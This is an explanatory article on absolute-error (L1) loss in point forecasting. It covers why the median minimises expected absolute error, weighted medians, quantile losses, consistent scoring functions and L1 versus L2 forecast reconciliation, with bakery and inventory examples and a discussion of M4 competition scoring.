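# Absolute-error loss in point forecasting: medians, weights, and how L1 differs from L2 reconciliation

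## Point forecasts, loss functions and series that must add up

A point forecast is a single number for an uncertain quantity, such as tomorrow's sales of a product or next month's demand for electricity. A full description of the uncertainty would list every possible outcome with its probability, but many decisions require one number. For example, a baker deciding tonight how many birthday cakes to make for tomorrow might put the chance of selling none at 30%, one at 30%, two at 20%, four at 10%, and nine, if an office places a bulk order, at 10%. Which number should the baker forecast?

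The baker's five probabilities form a predictive distribution, which is the set of probabilities a forecaster gives to all possible outcomes. Its cumulative distribution function, $F$, gives the probability that the outcome is at most a given number. Here $F(1)$ is 0.6 and $F(2)$ is 0.8.

A distribution can be summarized by a single number in several ways. The mean is the average of the outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and for the cakes it is 2. The median is a value with at least half of the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it, which here is 1. The median is the quantile at level 0.5, and other quantiles divide the probability in different proportions. The quantile at level 0.85 is 4, because the chance of selling two cakes or fewer is 0.8 and the chance of selling four or fewer is 0.9.

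### How the loss picks the forecast

To choose among these numbers, the baker needs a rule for how bad each possible miss would be. Statisticians call such a rule a loss function, or a scoring function when they use it to grade forecasters. It assigns a penalty to each pair of a forecast $x$ and an outcome $y$. Absolute error, or L1 loss, is the size of the gap, $|x-y|$. Squared error, or L2 loss, is the square of the gap, $(x-y)^2$.

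Nobody knows tonight which penalty tomorrow will bring, but the baker can work out the expected loss, which is the average of the possible penalties weighted by their probabilities. For a forecast of one cake, the expected absolute error is 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.6. The same sum for the other combinations gives these figures:

| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
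|---|---|---|
| 1 cake (the median) | 1.6 | 7.8 |
| 2 cakes (the mean) | 1.8 | 6.8 |

The better forecast is one cake under absolute error and two under squared error, although the baker's beliefs about tomorrow are the same in both columns. The bulk order accounts for most of the difference. If the forecast is one cake, an order for nine is a miss of eight, which adds 0.8 to the expected absolute error and 6.4 to the expected squared error. Squared error therefore pulls the forecast much harder towards the rare large outcome.

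The general rule, in the form that Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, gives it, is that the best point forecast under a loss $L$ is the number with the least expected loss under the forecaster's own predictive distribution:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \mathbb{E}_F\, L(x, Y).$$

Here $Y$ is the unknown outcome and $\mathbb{E}_F$ is the average over the distribution $F$. The best forecast under squared error is always the mean, and under absolute error it is always a median. The two are equal when the distribution is symmetric, such as the bell curve, and usually differ when it is skewed. Slow-selling goods are an extreme case. *Error measures*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, considers items that sell on average 0.05, 0.3 or 0.6 units per period and follow the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. The median is zero for all three, so a forecaster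 who minimises absolute error will predict zero sales in every period.

### Averages over many forecasts

One forecast and one outcome say little about skill, so evaluators average the loss over many cases. With outcomes $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ and forecasts $\hat{y}_1, \ldots, \hat{y}_n$, the usual averages are the mean absolute error (MAE), the mean squared error (MSE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE):

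$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i - \hat{y}_i|, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}}.$$

The MSE of a sales forecast is in squared units, which few people can interpret. Taking the root converts it back to units sold and never changes which of two models has the lower score. Forecasters disagree about whether an error is forecast minus outcome or the reverse, but the sign does not affect the result of any of the three formulas.

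MAE and MSE can rank the same forecasts in opposite orders. *Error measures* gives an example in which demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. Forecaster A predicts 11 every month, and forecaster B predicts half a unit too low every month. B has the lower MAE, 0.5 against 1, and the lower MSE, 0.25 against 1. If one month's demand changes from 10 to 20 and the forecasts stay the same, B still has the lower MAE, 1.5 against 1.8, but A has the lower MSE, 9 against 11.25.

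When a forecaster's target does not match the evaluator's score, a constant forecast can beat one based on full knowledge of the process. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. A statistician, who knew the process that generated the data, predicted the true mean each day. An optimist always predicted 5, and a pessimist always predicted 0.05. Under squared error the statistician did best, with 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. Under absolute error the pessimist came first, with 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97, because the distribution was so skewed that its median was less than half its mean. An equally informed forecaster who knew the score in advance and reported the median had an absolute error of 0.86.

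The fault therefore lay in scoring mean forecasts by absolute error, and the remedy is to choose the score, or the summary of the distribution wanted, before anyone forecasts. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) likewise notes that a forecaster who had known that absolute error would apply would have reported the median. Practice has often been less careful. Gneiting cites a 2007 survey in which 36% of business respondents used absolute error and 9% squared error, while squared error was the most popular score in academic journals in 2008.

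L1 and L2 are two ways of measuring the distance between lists of numbers. L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between matching entries. L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which is the ordinary straight-line distance. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, describes the MAE and the mean squared error (MSE) as averaged forms of these distances, and calls the choice between them one of the oldest questions in statistics.

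Fitting by least absolute deviations is older than least squares. According to Farebrother's *Boscovich, Rogerius Josephus*, the Jesuit scientist Roger Boscovich, who had helped measure an arc of the meridian near Rome, wanted to fit a straight line to five observations that did not all lie on one. In 1757 he proposed choosing, among the lines whose errors sum to zero, the one with the smallest sum of absolute errors. By 1760 he could find it geometrically, using a weighted median, the value with half of the total weight on each side. Pierre-Simon Laplace recast the method in algebra in 1793, but according to an article in the statistics magazine *Significance*, he could not compute such fits with several unknowns, which astronomers needed for orbits. Adrien-Marie Legendre published least squares in 1805, and Carl Friedrich Gauss claimed in 1809 to have used it since 1795. Least squares leads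 to linear equations that a person can solve by hand, and within a decade it was a standard tool of astronomers and surveyors.

### Series that are sums of other series

Suppose the bakery has two branches, North and South. Each branch needs a forecast of its own cake sales, and the owner, who buys flour for both, needs a forecast of the total. The two branches' sales and their total form a hierarchy, a set of series in which some are sums of others. The most detailed series, here the two branches, are called the bottom series. Hierarchies may run from country to state to region, or from a brand to a single product in a single shop. They can also run over time, as days sum to weeks. *Forecast reconciliation* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any series that obey linear constraints.

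A matrix of zeros and ones records which series add up to which. If $\mathbf{b}_t$ is the list of bottom series at time $t$ and $\mathbf{y}_t$ is the list of all series, then $\mathbf{y}_t = S\mathbf{b}_t$, where $S$ is the summing matrix. For the bakery,

$$\begin{bmatrix} y_{\text{Total}} \\ y_{\text{North}} \\ y_{\text{South}} \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} y_{\text{North}} \\ y_{\text{South}} \end{bmatrix}.$$

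The first row adds the branches, and the other two each copy one. A larger hierarchy needs only a larger $S$, with one row for every series and one column for every bottom series.

Past sales satisfy this equation automatically, but forecasts generally do not, because forecasters often model each series separately. These separate forecasts are called base forecasts, written $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$. *Forecasting hierarchies*, another chapter of the demand-forecasting textbook, simulates three products, one with a rising trend, one with a yearly season and one with neither. Separate models pick up the trend and the season in the products, but both patterns are faint in the total, and the automatic procedure forecasts a flat line for it. The product forecasts therefore add up to a rising, seasonal series that doesn't match the flat forecast for the total.

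Forecasts are coherent if they add up the way the data do. Reconciliation adjusts base forecasts to make them coherent, and the reconciled forecasts are written $\tilde{\mathbf{y}}$. The simplest way to get coherent forecasts is the bottom-up approach, which keeps the bottom forecasts as they are and sums them, so that $\tilde{\mathbf{y}} = S\hat{\mathbf{b}}$. OTexts' *The bottom-up approach* notes that this loses no information through aggregation but relies on the noisiest series.

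Other methods use every base forecast. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation*, treat reconciliation as finding the coherent forecasts that minimize a loss on the changes to the base forecasts. The methods differ in the loss they use. L2 reconciliation adds up the squared changes, and L1 reconciliation adds up the absolute changes. In a small example from *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025), the base forecasts for two parts are 1.5 and 5.6 and the base forecast for their total is 8.7, so the parts sum to 1.6 less than the total. L2 reconciliation with equal weights spreads this gap evenly, raising each part and lowering the total by about 0.53, to 2.03, 6.13 and 8.17.

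Equal weights make sense only if the base forecasts are equally trustworthy. Otherwise, a forecaster can give each series $i$ a weight $w_i$, with larger weights for more trusted forecasts, so that moving those forecasts adds more to the loss. The covariance matrix of the base forecast errors, $W$, describes their reliability more fully. Its diagonal entries measure the spread of each series' errors, and its off-diagonal entries measure how the errors of two series vary together. Minimum-trace reconciliation, or MinT, is L2 reconciliation with weights taken from the inverse of $W$.

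### Three problems called "L1"

Absolute values enter this work at three places, and forecasters use the label "L1" for all of them:

- (a) Absolute error against the outcome: for one series, choose the number $x$ that minimises the expected gap $\mathbb{E}|Y - x|$.
- (b) L1 distance between forecasts: among all coherent forecasts, choose the $\tilde{\mathbf{y}}$ that minimises $\sum_i w_i |\tilde{y}_i - \hat{y}_i|$, the weighted sum of absolute changes to the base forecasts.
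- (c) Least expected absolute error subject to coherence: among all coherent forecasts, choose the $\tilde{\mathbf{y}}$ that minimises $\sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}|Y_i - \tilde{y}_i|$, the weighted sum of expected gaps to the outcomes.

L1 reconciliation is problem (b). Problem (c) sounds like the natural goal for anyone whose forecasts must add up and will be scored by MAE. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), a commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts, describes a version of problem (c) for percentage errors but questions whether anyone should want its solution.

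The bakery example shows how much the solutions to the three problems can differ. Suppose North and South each have the cake distribution given at the start, their sales are independent, and all three series have equal weight. Solving problem (a) for each series alone gives the medians, which are 1 for North, 1 for South and 3 for the total. The total's median is 3 because the branches together sell two cakes or fewer with probability 0.48 and three or fewer with probability 0.60. These forecasts are not coherent, since the branch forecasts add up to 2.

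If the baker takes them as base forecasts, problem (b) has many solutions. Lowering the total to 2 changes the forecasts by one cake in all, and so does raising either branch to 2 or splitting the one-cake change between the total and a branch. The base forecasts contain no further information for choosing among these solutions.

Problem (c) uses the probabilities, and its only solution is 1 for each branch and 2 for the total. The expected absolute errors of the three series sum to 5.92. Raising one branch to 2 and keeping the total at 3 would give 6.08. The incoherent medians give 5.88, so requiring the forecasts to add up raises the sum by 0.04 of a cake.

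If the baker had started from the means instead, the base forecasts would have been 2, 2 and 4. These already add up, so L1 reconciliation would leave them unchanged, and the expected absolute error would be 6.48.

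## Working out which number absolute error rewards

Raising a forecast increases its distance from every outcome below it and reduces its distance from every outcome above it, so the net effect depends on how much probability lies on each side. For the baker's cakes, raising the forecast from zero to one increases the error by one cake with probability 0.3 and reduces it by one with probability 0.7, so the expected absolute error falls from 2 to 1.6. Raising it to two increases the error by one cake with probability 0.6 and reduces it by one with probability 0.4, so the expected error rises to 1.8.

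### The slope of the expected error

Calculus turns this bookkeeping into a general rule. Suppose the quantity varies continuously, like the weight of flour the bakery uses in a day, and let $f$ be its probability density, the function whose area between two values is the probability of an outcome between them. Splitting the expected absolute error at the forecast $x$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}|Y-x| = \int_{-\infty}^{x}(x-y)f(y)\,dy + \int_{x}^{\infty}(y-x)f(y)\,dy.$$

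Now raise $x$ by a small amount $h$. Every gap in the left-hand integral grows by $h$, and the outcomes there have total probability $F(x)$, so that integral grows by about $hF(x)$. The right-hand integral shrinks by about $h(1-F(x))$. A few outcomes cross from one side of the forecast to the other, but their gaps are so small that they change the total only by something of the order of $h^2$, which vanishes in the limit. Dividing by $h$ leaves the slope:

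$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\mathbb{E}|Y-x| = F(x) - \bigl(1-F(x)\bigr) = 2F(x)-1.$$

SLDS LMU's *L1 Risk Minimizer (Deep-Dive)*, a set of slides for a machine-learning course, derives the same formula using Leibniz's rule for differentiating an integral whose limits depend on $x$. The slope is zero at the median, where $F(x)=1/2$. Because $F$ never falls as $x$ rises, the slope never falls either, so the curve has only one valley.

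The minimizer of squared error is easier to find. Expanding the square gives $\mathbb{E}(Y-x)^2 = \mathbb{E}[Y^2] - 2x\,\mathbb{E}[Y] + x^2$, whose slope in $x$, $2(x-\mathbb{E}[Y])$, is zero at the mean. Satman (2022), in *Teaching the Median with Terms of Absolute Value, Differentiability, and Optimization*, does the same for a sample by setting the slope of $\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2$ to zero, which gives the sample mean.

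The slope for absolute error depends on the distribution only through $F(x)$, the probability of an outcome at or below the forecast, so how far outcomes lie from the forecast has no effect on it. The slope for squared error depends on the mean, to which every outcome contributes in proportion to its size. If the baker's possible office order were for ninety cakes instead of nine, the mean would rise from 2 to 10.1 and the median would still be 1. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, describes this as a local property, meaning that probability can move around above or below the median without changing it, as long as none of it crosses the median.

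### Counting points in a sample

Forecasters often have a list of past outcomes but no distribution, and they can then find the best forecast by counting instead of using calculus. Suppose the bakery sold 10, 12, 15, 20 and 38 loaves on the last five Saturdays, and the baker wants the number with the smallest total distance to all five. Between 12 and 15, two of the outcomes are below the forecast and three are above it, so each extra loaf adds two to the total distance and removes three. Between 15 and 20, three are below and two are above, so each extra loaf raises the total by one. The total is 39 at 12 loaves, 36 at 15, 41 at 20, and 40 at the mean of 19.

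The slope of the total absolute error is the number of points below the forecast minus the number above. Hanley, Joseph and colleagues (2001), in *Visualizing the Median as the Minimum-Deviation Location*, teach this with a row of lifts spaced unevenly along a wall. When asked where to wait for whichever lift comes next, many students choose the mean position, which minimises the average squared distance. The median position minimises the average walk, because anyone who steps away from it moves away from more lifts than they approach.

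Pairing the points gives a proof without slopes. The distances from a forecast to 10 and to 38 add up to 28 if the forecast lies between them, and to more if it lies outside. Likewise, the distances to 12 and 20 add up to at least 8. The distance to 15 is zero only if the forecast is 15. The smallest possible total is therefore 28 + 8 + 0 = 36, and only a forecast of 15 attains it. If 15 is removed, every forecast from 12 to 20 has the same total of 36, so an even number of points can have a range of best forecasts.

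### When the distribution jumps or goes flat

The condition $F(x)=1/2$ can have no solution or many. Counts such as cakes have no density, so their $F$ rises in jumps. For the baker, it jumps from 0.3 to 0.6 at one cake, skipping 0.5. The slope of the expected error is $2 \times 0.3 - 1 = -0.4$ just below one cake and $2 \times 0.6 - 1 = 0.2$ just above it, so the curve has a corner at one cake, where the expected error is smallest.

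Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A United Probabilistic Approach to Minimising the Sum of Absolute Values*, use a definition that covers jumps: $m$ is a median if $P(Y \le m) \ge 1/2$ and $P(Y \ge m) \ge 1/2$. Their proof that such an $m$ is a best forecast compares it with any higher forecast $x$. Moving from $m$ up to $x$ adds exactly $x-m$ to the error for every outcome at or below $m$, and it saves at most $x-m$ for every outcome above $m$. Hence

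$$\mathbb{E}|Y-x| - \mathbb{E}|Y-m| \;\ge\; (x-m)\bigl(2P(Y\le m)-1\bigr) \;\ge\; 0,$$

and the mirror image of the argument deals with lower forecasts.

If $F$ equals one half over an interval, every number in that interval is a median. For example, when the outcome is 1 or 2 with equal probability, any forecast from 1 to 2 has an expected absolute error of 0.5. Feng and colleagues prove that the medians always form a closed interval, often a single point, and that every number outside it has a larger expected absolute error, provided the expected absolute error is finite. Koenker notes that statisticians conventionally take the smallest value in the interval. All medians have the same expected absolute error, but the choice among them can matter to a forecaster who also wants forecasts to add up.

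### Giving some points more weight

Some past days may be a better guide to tomorrow than others. If the baker gives each past value $a_i$ a weight $w_i$, the quantity to minimise becomes $\sum_i w_i|x-a_i|$. The counting argument still works with weights in place of counts, so the slope is the total weight below the forecast minus the total weight above it. The best forecast is the weighted median, the first value at which the running total of the weights, added from the smallest value to the largest, reaches half of the total weight. If the running total is exactly half at that value, every number from there to the next value is equally good.

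Suppose the baker gives the Saturday with 20 loaves the most weight, because its weather matched tomorrow's forecast:

| Loaves sold | Weight | Running total | Weighted sum of distances from this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 9.5 |
| 12 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 7.9 |
| 15 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 5.9 |
| 38 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 18.5 |

The running total of the weights passes one half at 20 loaves, so the weighted median is 20, while the unweighted median was 15. The slope is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1 between 15 and 20, and 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 beyond 20. Feng and colleagues get the rule without a new proof. They divide the weights by their sum and treat them as probabilities, so the weighted sum becomes the expected absolute error of a random variable, and the best forecast is again its median.

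A whole interval of forecasts minimises the sum only if the weights split into two groups with equal totals, one on the low values and the other on the high values. Feng and colleagues correct a published version of this rule that allows any split into equal totals. Their counterexample puts weights of about 0.285, 0.333, 0.215 and 0.167 on the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. The weights on 1 and 3 add up to exactly one half, yet 2 is the only best forecast.

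These weights are fixed before the outcome is known. A weight that depends on the outcome, as in percentage error, moves the best forecast away from the median.

### Three skewed distributions

The gap between median and mean depends on the shape of the distribution. The logarithm of a lognormal quantity is normally distributed, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Taking the exponential preserves the order of outcomes, so half of them still lie below $e^{\mu}$, which is the median. The mean is $e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$, because the exponential stretches high values more than it compresses low ones. The ratio of mean to median is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, which is 1.13 at $\sigma = 0.5$, 1.65 at $\sigma = 1$ and 7.39 at $\sigma = 2$. At $\sigma = 1$, a forecaster who reports the mean will be too high 69% of the time.

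The gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 1, Gamma(2,1), has a milder skew. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* models each bottom series with it. Its distribution function is $F(x) = 1-(1+x)e^{-x}$. The median has no simple formula, but solving $F(x)=1/2$ numerically gives 1.678, compared with a mean of 2.

Suppose sales of a slow-selling product follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.5 units per period. The chance of no sales is $e^{-0.5}=0.607$, so the median is 0. A forecast of zero has an expected absolute error equal to the mean, 0.50. Between 0 and 1, the expected error rises by $2 \times 0.607 - 1 = 0.213$ per unit of forecast, so forecasting the mean instead adds 0.107, for a total of 0.607. The median stays at zero as long as the chance of no sales is at least one half, which holds for Poisson means up to 0.693 units per period.

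| Distribution | Median | Mean | Expected absolute error: median / mean | Expected squared error: median / mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, $\mu=0$, $\sigma=1$ | 1 | 1.649 | 1.126 / 1.263 | 5.09 / 4.67 |
| Gamma(2,1) | 1.678 | 2 | 1.052 / 1.083 | 2.10 / 2.00 |
| Poisson, rate 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.500 / 0.607 | 0.75 / 0.50 |

A forecaster who reports the mean under absolute error loses 3% for the gamma distribution, 12% for the lognormal and 21% for the Poisson. R-bloggers' *Are you sure you're precise?* (2019) says that zero will always be among the most accurate forecasts by MAE for intermittent demand, meaning demand with many periods of no sales. That is certain only when at least half of the periods have no sales, and a shop that followed the forecast would stock nothing.

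However skewed the distribution, the mean $\mu_Y$ and a median $m$ can't be more than one standard deviation apart. The proof takes one line:

$$|\mu_Y-m| = |\mathbb{E}(Y-m)| \le \mathbb{E}|Y-m| \le \mathbb{E}|Y-\mu_Y| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}(Y-\mu_Y)^2}.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because positive and negative differences can cancel in an average but not in an average of absolute values. The middle one holds because no number, including the mean, has a lower expected absolute error than the median. The last holds because an average of absolute values never exceeds the square root of the average of their squares. In the three examples, the gap between the mean and the median is 0.30, 0.23 and 0.71 standard deviations. It can reach one standard deviation. For example, if the outcome is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the mean and standard deviation are both 1, and 0 is one of the medians.

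### When too low and too high cost different amounts

Absolute error charges the same for a forecast that is one unit too low as for one that is one unit too high. The pinball loss drops this restriction. For a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$S_\alpha(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(y-x) & \text{if } y \ge x,\\ (1-\alpha)\,(x-y) & \text{if } y < x.\end{cases}$$

Repeating the slope argument gives $(1-\alpha)F(x) - \alpha(1-F(x)) = F(x)-\alpha$, so the best forecast is the quantile at level $\alpha$. At $\alpha=1/2$ the pinball loss is half the absolute error, so both have the same best forecast. Koenker traces lopsided linear losses back at least to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1888.

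Gneiting (2011), in *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts*, relates the quantile level to the costs of forecasting too low and too high. Suppose each cake the baker fails to supply costs 4 in lost profit and goodwill, and each unsold cake costs 1. The level is then 4/(4+1) = 0.8. The baker's $F$ reaches 0.8 at two cakes and stays there until four, so two, three and four cakes have the same expected cost, 4.5, compared with 5.5 for the median forecast of one cake.

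Squared error also has asymmetric versions, whose best forecasts are called expectiles. The mean is the expectile at level 1/2, just as the median is the quantile at level 1/2.

### Which losses the median minimises

An evaluator may start from the other end, by asking forecasters for a particular summary of their distributions and then looking for a loss that suits the request. Statisticians call a rule that turns a distribution into such a summary a functional. The mean is one, and so is the median, although it sometimes returns an interval. Gneiting calls a scoring function $S$ consistent for a functional $T$ when the inequality

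$$\mathbb{E}_F\,S(x,Y) \ge \mathbb{E}_F\,S(t,Y)$$

holds for any forecast $x$, any value $t$ in $T(F)$ and any distribution $F$ under consideration. A forecaster who believes $F$ and reports what the evaluator asked for can then expect no better score from any other number. The scoring function is strictly consistent if every number outside $T(F)$ has a worse expected score. Absolute error is strictly consistent for the median among distributions with a finite mean, and squared error is strictly consistent for the mean among distributions with a finite variance.

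A functional is elicitable if at least one strictly consistent scoring function exists for it. Means, quantiles and expectiles are elicitable, but the variance is not. Suppose some score were strictly consistent for the variance. If the outcome is certain to be 0, the variance is 0, so a report of 0 must have the best expected score. The same is true if the outcome is certain to be 10. A report of 0 must then also be best when a fair coin toss decides between the two outcomes, because its expected score is the average of its scores in the two certain cases, and no other report does better in either. But the variance of the coin toss is 25, so no such score can exist.

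Gneiting uses this kind of argument to show that conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure of financial risk that averages the outcomes worse than a chosen quantile, is not elicitable. He left open whether the mode, the most likely value, is elicitable. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) lists it as not elicitable, based on later work.

Absolute error is not the only loss that the median minimises. Under mild smoothness conditions, Gneiting reports, the consistent scoring functions for the median are exactly those of the form

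$$S(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|g(x)-g(y)|,$$

where $g$ is any function that never decreases. If $g$ always increases, the score is strictly consistent wherever its expected value is finite. Choosing $g(t)=t$ gives half the absolute error, and for positive quantities $g(t)=\log t$ gives an absolute error on the logarithmic scale. The family is this wide because an increasing function keeps outcomes in order, so the median of $g(Y)$ is $g$ of the median of $Y$.

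Taking logarithms before scoring preserves the median as the best forecast, but not the mean. For the Gamma(2,1) distribution, absolute error on logarithms still leads to the median of 1.678, but squared error on logarithms leads to 1.526, which is neither the median nor the mean. The losses consistent for the mean are a different family, the Bregman functions, which measure how far a convex curve lies, at the outcome, above its tangent line at the forecast.

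Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, show that every loss in the median's family is a weighted mixture of simple penalties. Each penalty has a threshold $\theta$, such as the number of loaves above which the bakery needs a second oven. The penalty is a fixed amount if the forecast and the outcome fall on opposite sides of $\theta$, and zero otherwise. Absolute error gives every threshold equal weight. If one forecaster's average penalty is lower than another's at every threshold, that forecaster does better under every loss in the family. An evaluator can check this by plotting both forecasters' average penalties against $\theta$.

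The lines often cross, and then the ranking depends on the choice of $g$. Suppose the outcomes on two days are 1 and 100, forecaster A predicts 2 and 100, and forecaster B predicts 1 and 110. A has the lower total absolute error, 1 against 10. If $g$ is the natural logarithm, B has the lower total, 0.10 against 0.69, because predicting double the outcome is a larger error on that scale than predicting a tenth too much. Absolute error and its multiples are the only losses in the family that depend only on the difference between forecast and outcome, so a miss of three loaves counts the same at a kiosk as at a factory.

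## Choosing between absolute and squared error

A forecaster who knows which number each loss rewards can choose the loss by working backwards from the use of the forecast. Rostami-Tabar (2026), in *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, recommends settling what the forecast is for, then which summary of the predictive distribution that use requires, then an error measure consistent with that summary, and only then starting to model. A forecaster who starts with the model gets whatever number its default loss happens to reward. Four questions settle most cases:

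1. What decision does the forecast feed? An order for stock needs a quantile, whose level depends on the costs of ordering too little and too much. A budget needs a mean.
2. Is the predictive distribution skewed? If it is symmetric, both losses lead to the same number. In Rostami-Tabar's lognormal example the mean is about 4.5 and the median about 2.5, so the choice matters a great deal.
3. Will anyone add the forecasts up? The means of the parts always sum to the mean of the total. Medians usually do not.
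4. How will the evaluator score the forecasts? If the score rewards a different number from the one the decision needs, the evaluator should change the score.

A shop may need more than one forecast for the same product, such as a high quantile for setting shelf stock and a mean for setting the purchasing budget. A forecaster can get both from a predictive distribution.

### How many units to stock

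Suppose a shop decides each evening how many units of a product to have on the shelf the next day. Each unit it is short costs $c_u$ in lost profit and goodwill, and each unit left over costs $c_o$. Up to a constant factor this is the pinball loss, so the best stock is a quantile, as it was for the baker's cakes. Its level is

$$\frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o}.$$

Equal costs put the level at one half, which makes the median the best stock and absolute error the right loss.

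The Poisson product that sells 0.5 units a day on average shows the effect of the costs. It sells nothing with probability 0.607, at most one unit with probability 0.910 and at most two with probability 0.986. The last three columns give the expected daily cost when a leftover unit costs 1 and a missing unit costs 1, 4 or 20.

| Units stocked | Average units short | Average units left over | Missing unit costs 1 | Missing unit costs 4 | Missing unit costs 20 |
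|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | **0.50** | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 0.107 | 0.607 | 0.71 | **1.03** | 2.74 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 1.516 | 1.53 | 1.58 | **1.84** |

The best stock is zero units at quantile level 0.5, one at 0.8 and two at 0.952. Stocking nothing is cheapest only while a missing unit costs less than about 1.54 times as much as a leftover one. Few shops selling goods that keep are in that position, because they can sell a leftover unit the next day and $c_o$ is only the cost of storing it.

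Real orders are coarser than this calculation assumes. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, found that a European retailer's shops could order only 168 of 929 products in single units, while 381 came in cartons of twelve. If a shop with empty shelves must order in packs of eight, forecasts of four and six both lead to one pack. Kolassa concludes that better forecasts usually improve retail stock less than people expect, except during promotions, when the quantities are much larger than a pack. *Error measures* recommends simulating the steps from forecast to order to see whether a gain in accuracy changes any decision.

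### A hundred slow sellers

If the shop carries 100 such products, each selling 0.5 units a day on average, the median forecast for each is zero, so the median forecasts add up to zero. Expected total sales are 50 units a day. If the products sell independently, total daily sales follow a Poisson distribution with mean 50, and the chance that the shop sells nothing in a day is about 2 × 10⁻²².

None of the forecasts in the list is a mistake under absolute error, and an evaluator who ranks product forecasts by MAE will prefer the zeros to forecasts of 0.5. Steve Morlidge points out in an article in *Forecasting Performance Evaluation and Reporting* that if at least half of the periods have no sales, the size of the other sales makes no difference. If customers order 500 units of a spare part at a time, one month in three, the forecast is still zero.

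Squared error avoids this because expectations add: $\mathbb{E}(Y_1 + \cdots + Y_{100}) = \mathbb{E}Y_1 + \cdots + \mathbb{E}Y_{100}$, whether or not the products' sales are related. A hundred forecasts of 0.5 add up to a purchasing budget for 50 units. The same holds over time, since a year's budget is the sum of its daily budgets.

The stock quantities do not add up either, and they should not. With a missing unit costing 4 and a leftover unit 1, the shop should stock one unit of each product, 100 in all, which is twice what it expects to sell. If the products were interchangeable and held as one pool, the shop would need only 56 units, the 0.8 quantile of total demand, because high demand for one product offsets low demand for another. *Forecasting hierarchies* gives this pooling effect as the main reason not to force quantile forecasts to add up.

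### Readable errors against unbiased totals

The best practical argument for the MAE is that it is easy to understand. If a forecaster misses by 1, 1, 1 and 9 units in four weeks, the MAE is 3, the average miss. The RMSE is 4.6, which is also in units but has no everyday meaning. The MAE also depends less on a few periods. The miss of 9 accounts for 75% of the total absolute error but 96% of the total squared error, so a single week may decide how models rank by MSE. This is a drawback if that week's data were recorded incorrectly, but an advantage if the shop must be ready for unusually large orders.

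On the other side, *Error measures* argues that fitting by squared error gives errors that average zero, at least if the forecaster understands the distribution well enough, whereas optimising the MAE may produce systematic bias, especially for counts. For anyone who uses the forecasts to plan capacity or budgets, avoiding that bias matters more than readability. A forecaster who fits by squared error can still report the MAE to managers alongside the MSE, but reporting another measure does not correct MAE-optimised forecasts that add up to zero.

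*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* describes a large empirical comparison that examined both the choice of measure and mismatches between the fitting loss and the score. It found only small discrepancies between the measures. This is good evidence that choosing the score carefully will often change the ranking of standard methods very little. It is weaker evidence about bias, because methods can rank the same under two scores even when all their totals are too low. The finding also doesn't hold for the slow sellers above, where the ranking of two simple forecasts depends on the score.

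### What the M4 and M5 competitions scored

The M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis started in 1982, are forecasting's best-known public tests, and their organisers have not always made the same choice between absolute and squared error. In 2018, M4 asked for forecasts of 100,000 series. According to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page, the organisers ranked point forecasts by the overall weighted average (OWA) of two measures. These were the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the MAE by the average error that a naive forecast made on past data, and sMAPE, a percentage error. The organisers divided each measure by the score of a simple benchmark and averaged the two ratios (Egrioglu and Fildes, 2020, *A Note on the Robustness of Performance of Methods and Rankings*). Petropoulos and Makridakis's 2020 editorial, *The M4 competition*, lists "statistically robust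 error measures" among the competition's innovations.

Dividing absolute error by a fixed scale doesn't change which forecast is best, so the median minimises expected MASE. For a skewed distribution, a different number generally minimises expected sMAPE, and each entrant could submit only one. The best entry under OWA was therefore a compromise between two targets, neither of which was the mean. Kolassa (2020), in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, an invited commentary on M4, objected that the best summary of a predictive distribution depends on the measure. Egrioglu and Fildes report that Kolassa proposed evaluating full predictive distributions instead, and that the organisers replied that a future competition could ask for prediction intervals at several confidence levels.

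Egrioglu and Fildes also recalculated the M4 ranking using the median error across series instead of the mean. First place passed from the entry by Slawek Smyl of Uber (0.8048) to the one by Pablo Montero-Manso and colleagues (0.8037). Such a small gap is weak evidence of which method is better, but the leaders' order did depend on how the organisers averaged the errors.

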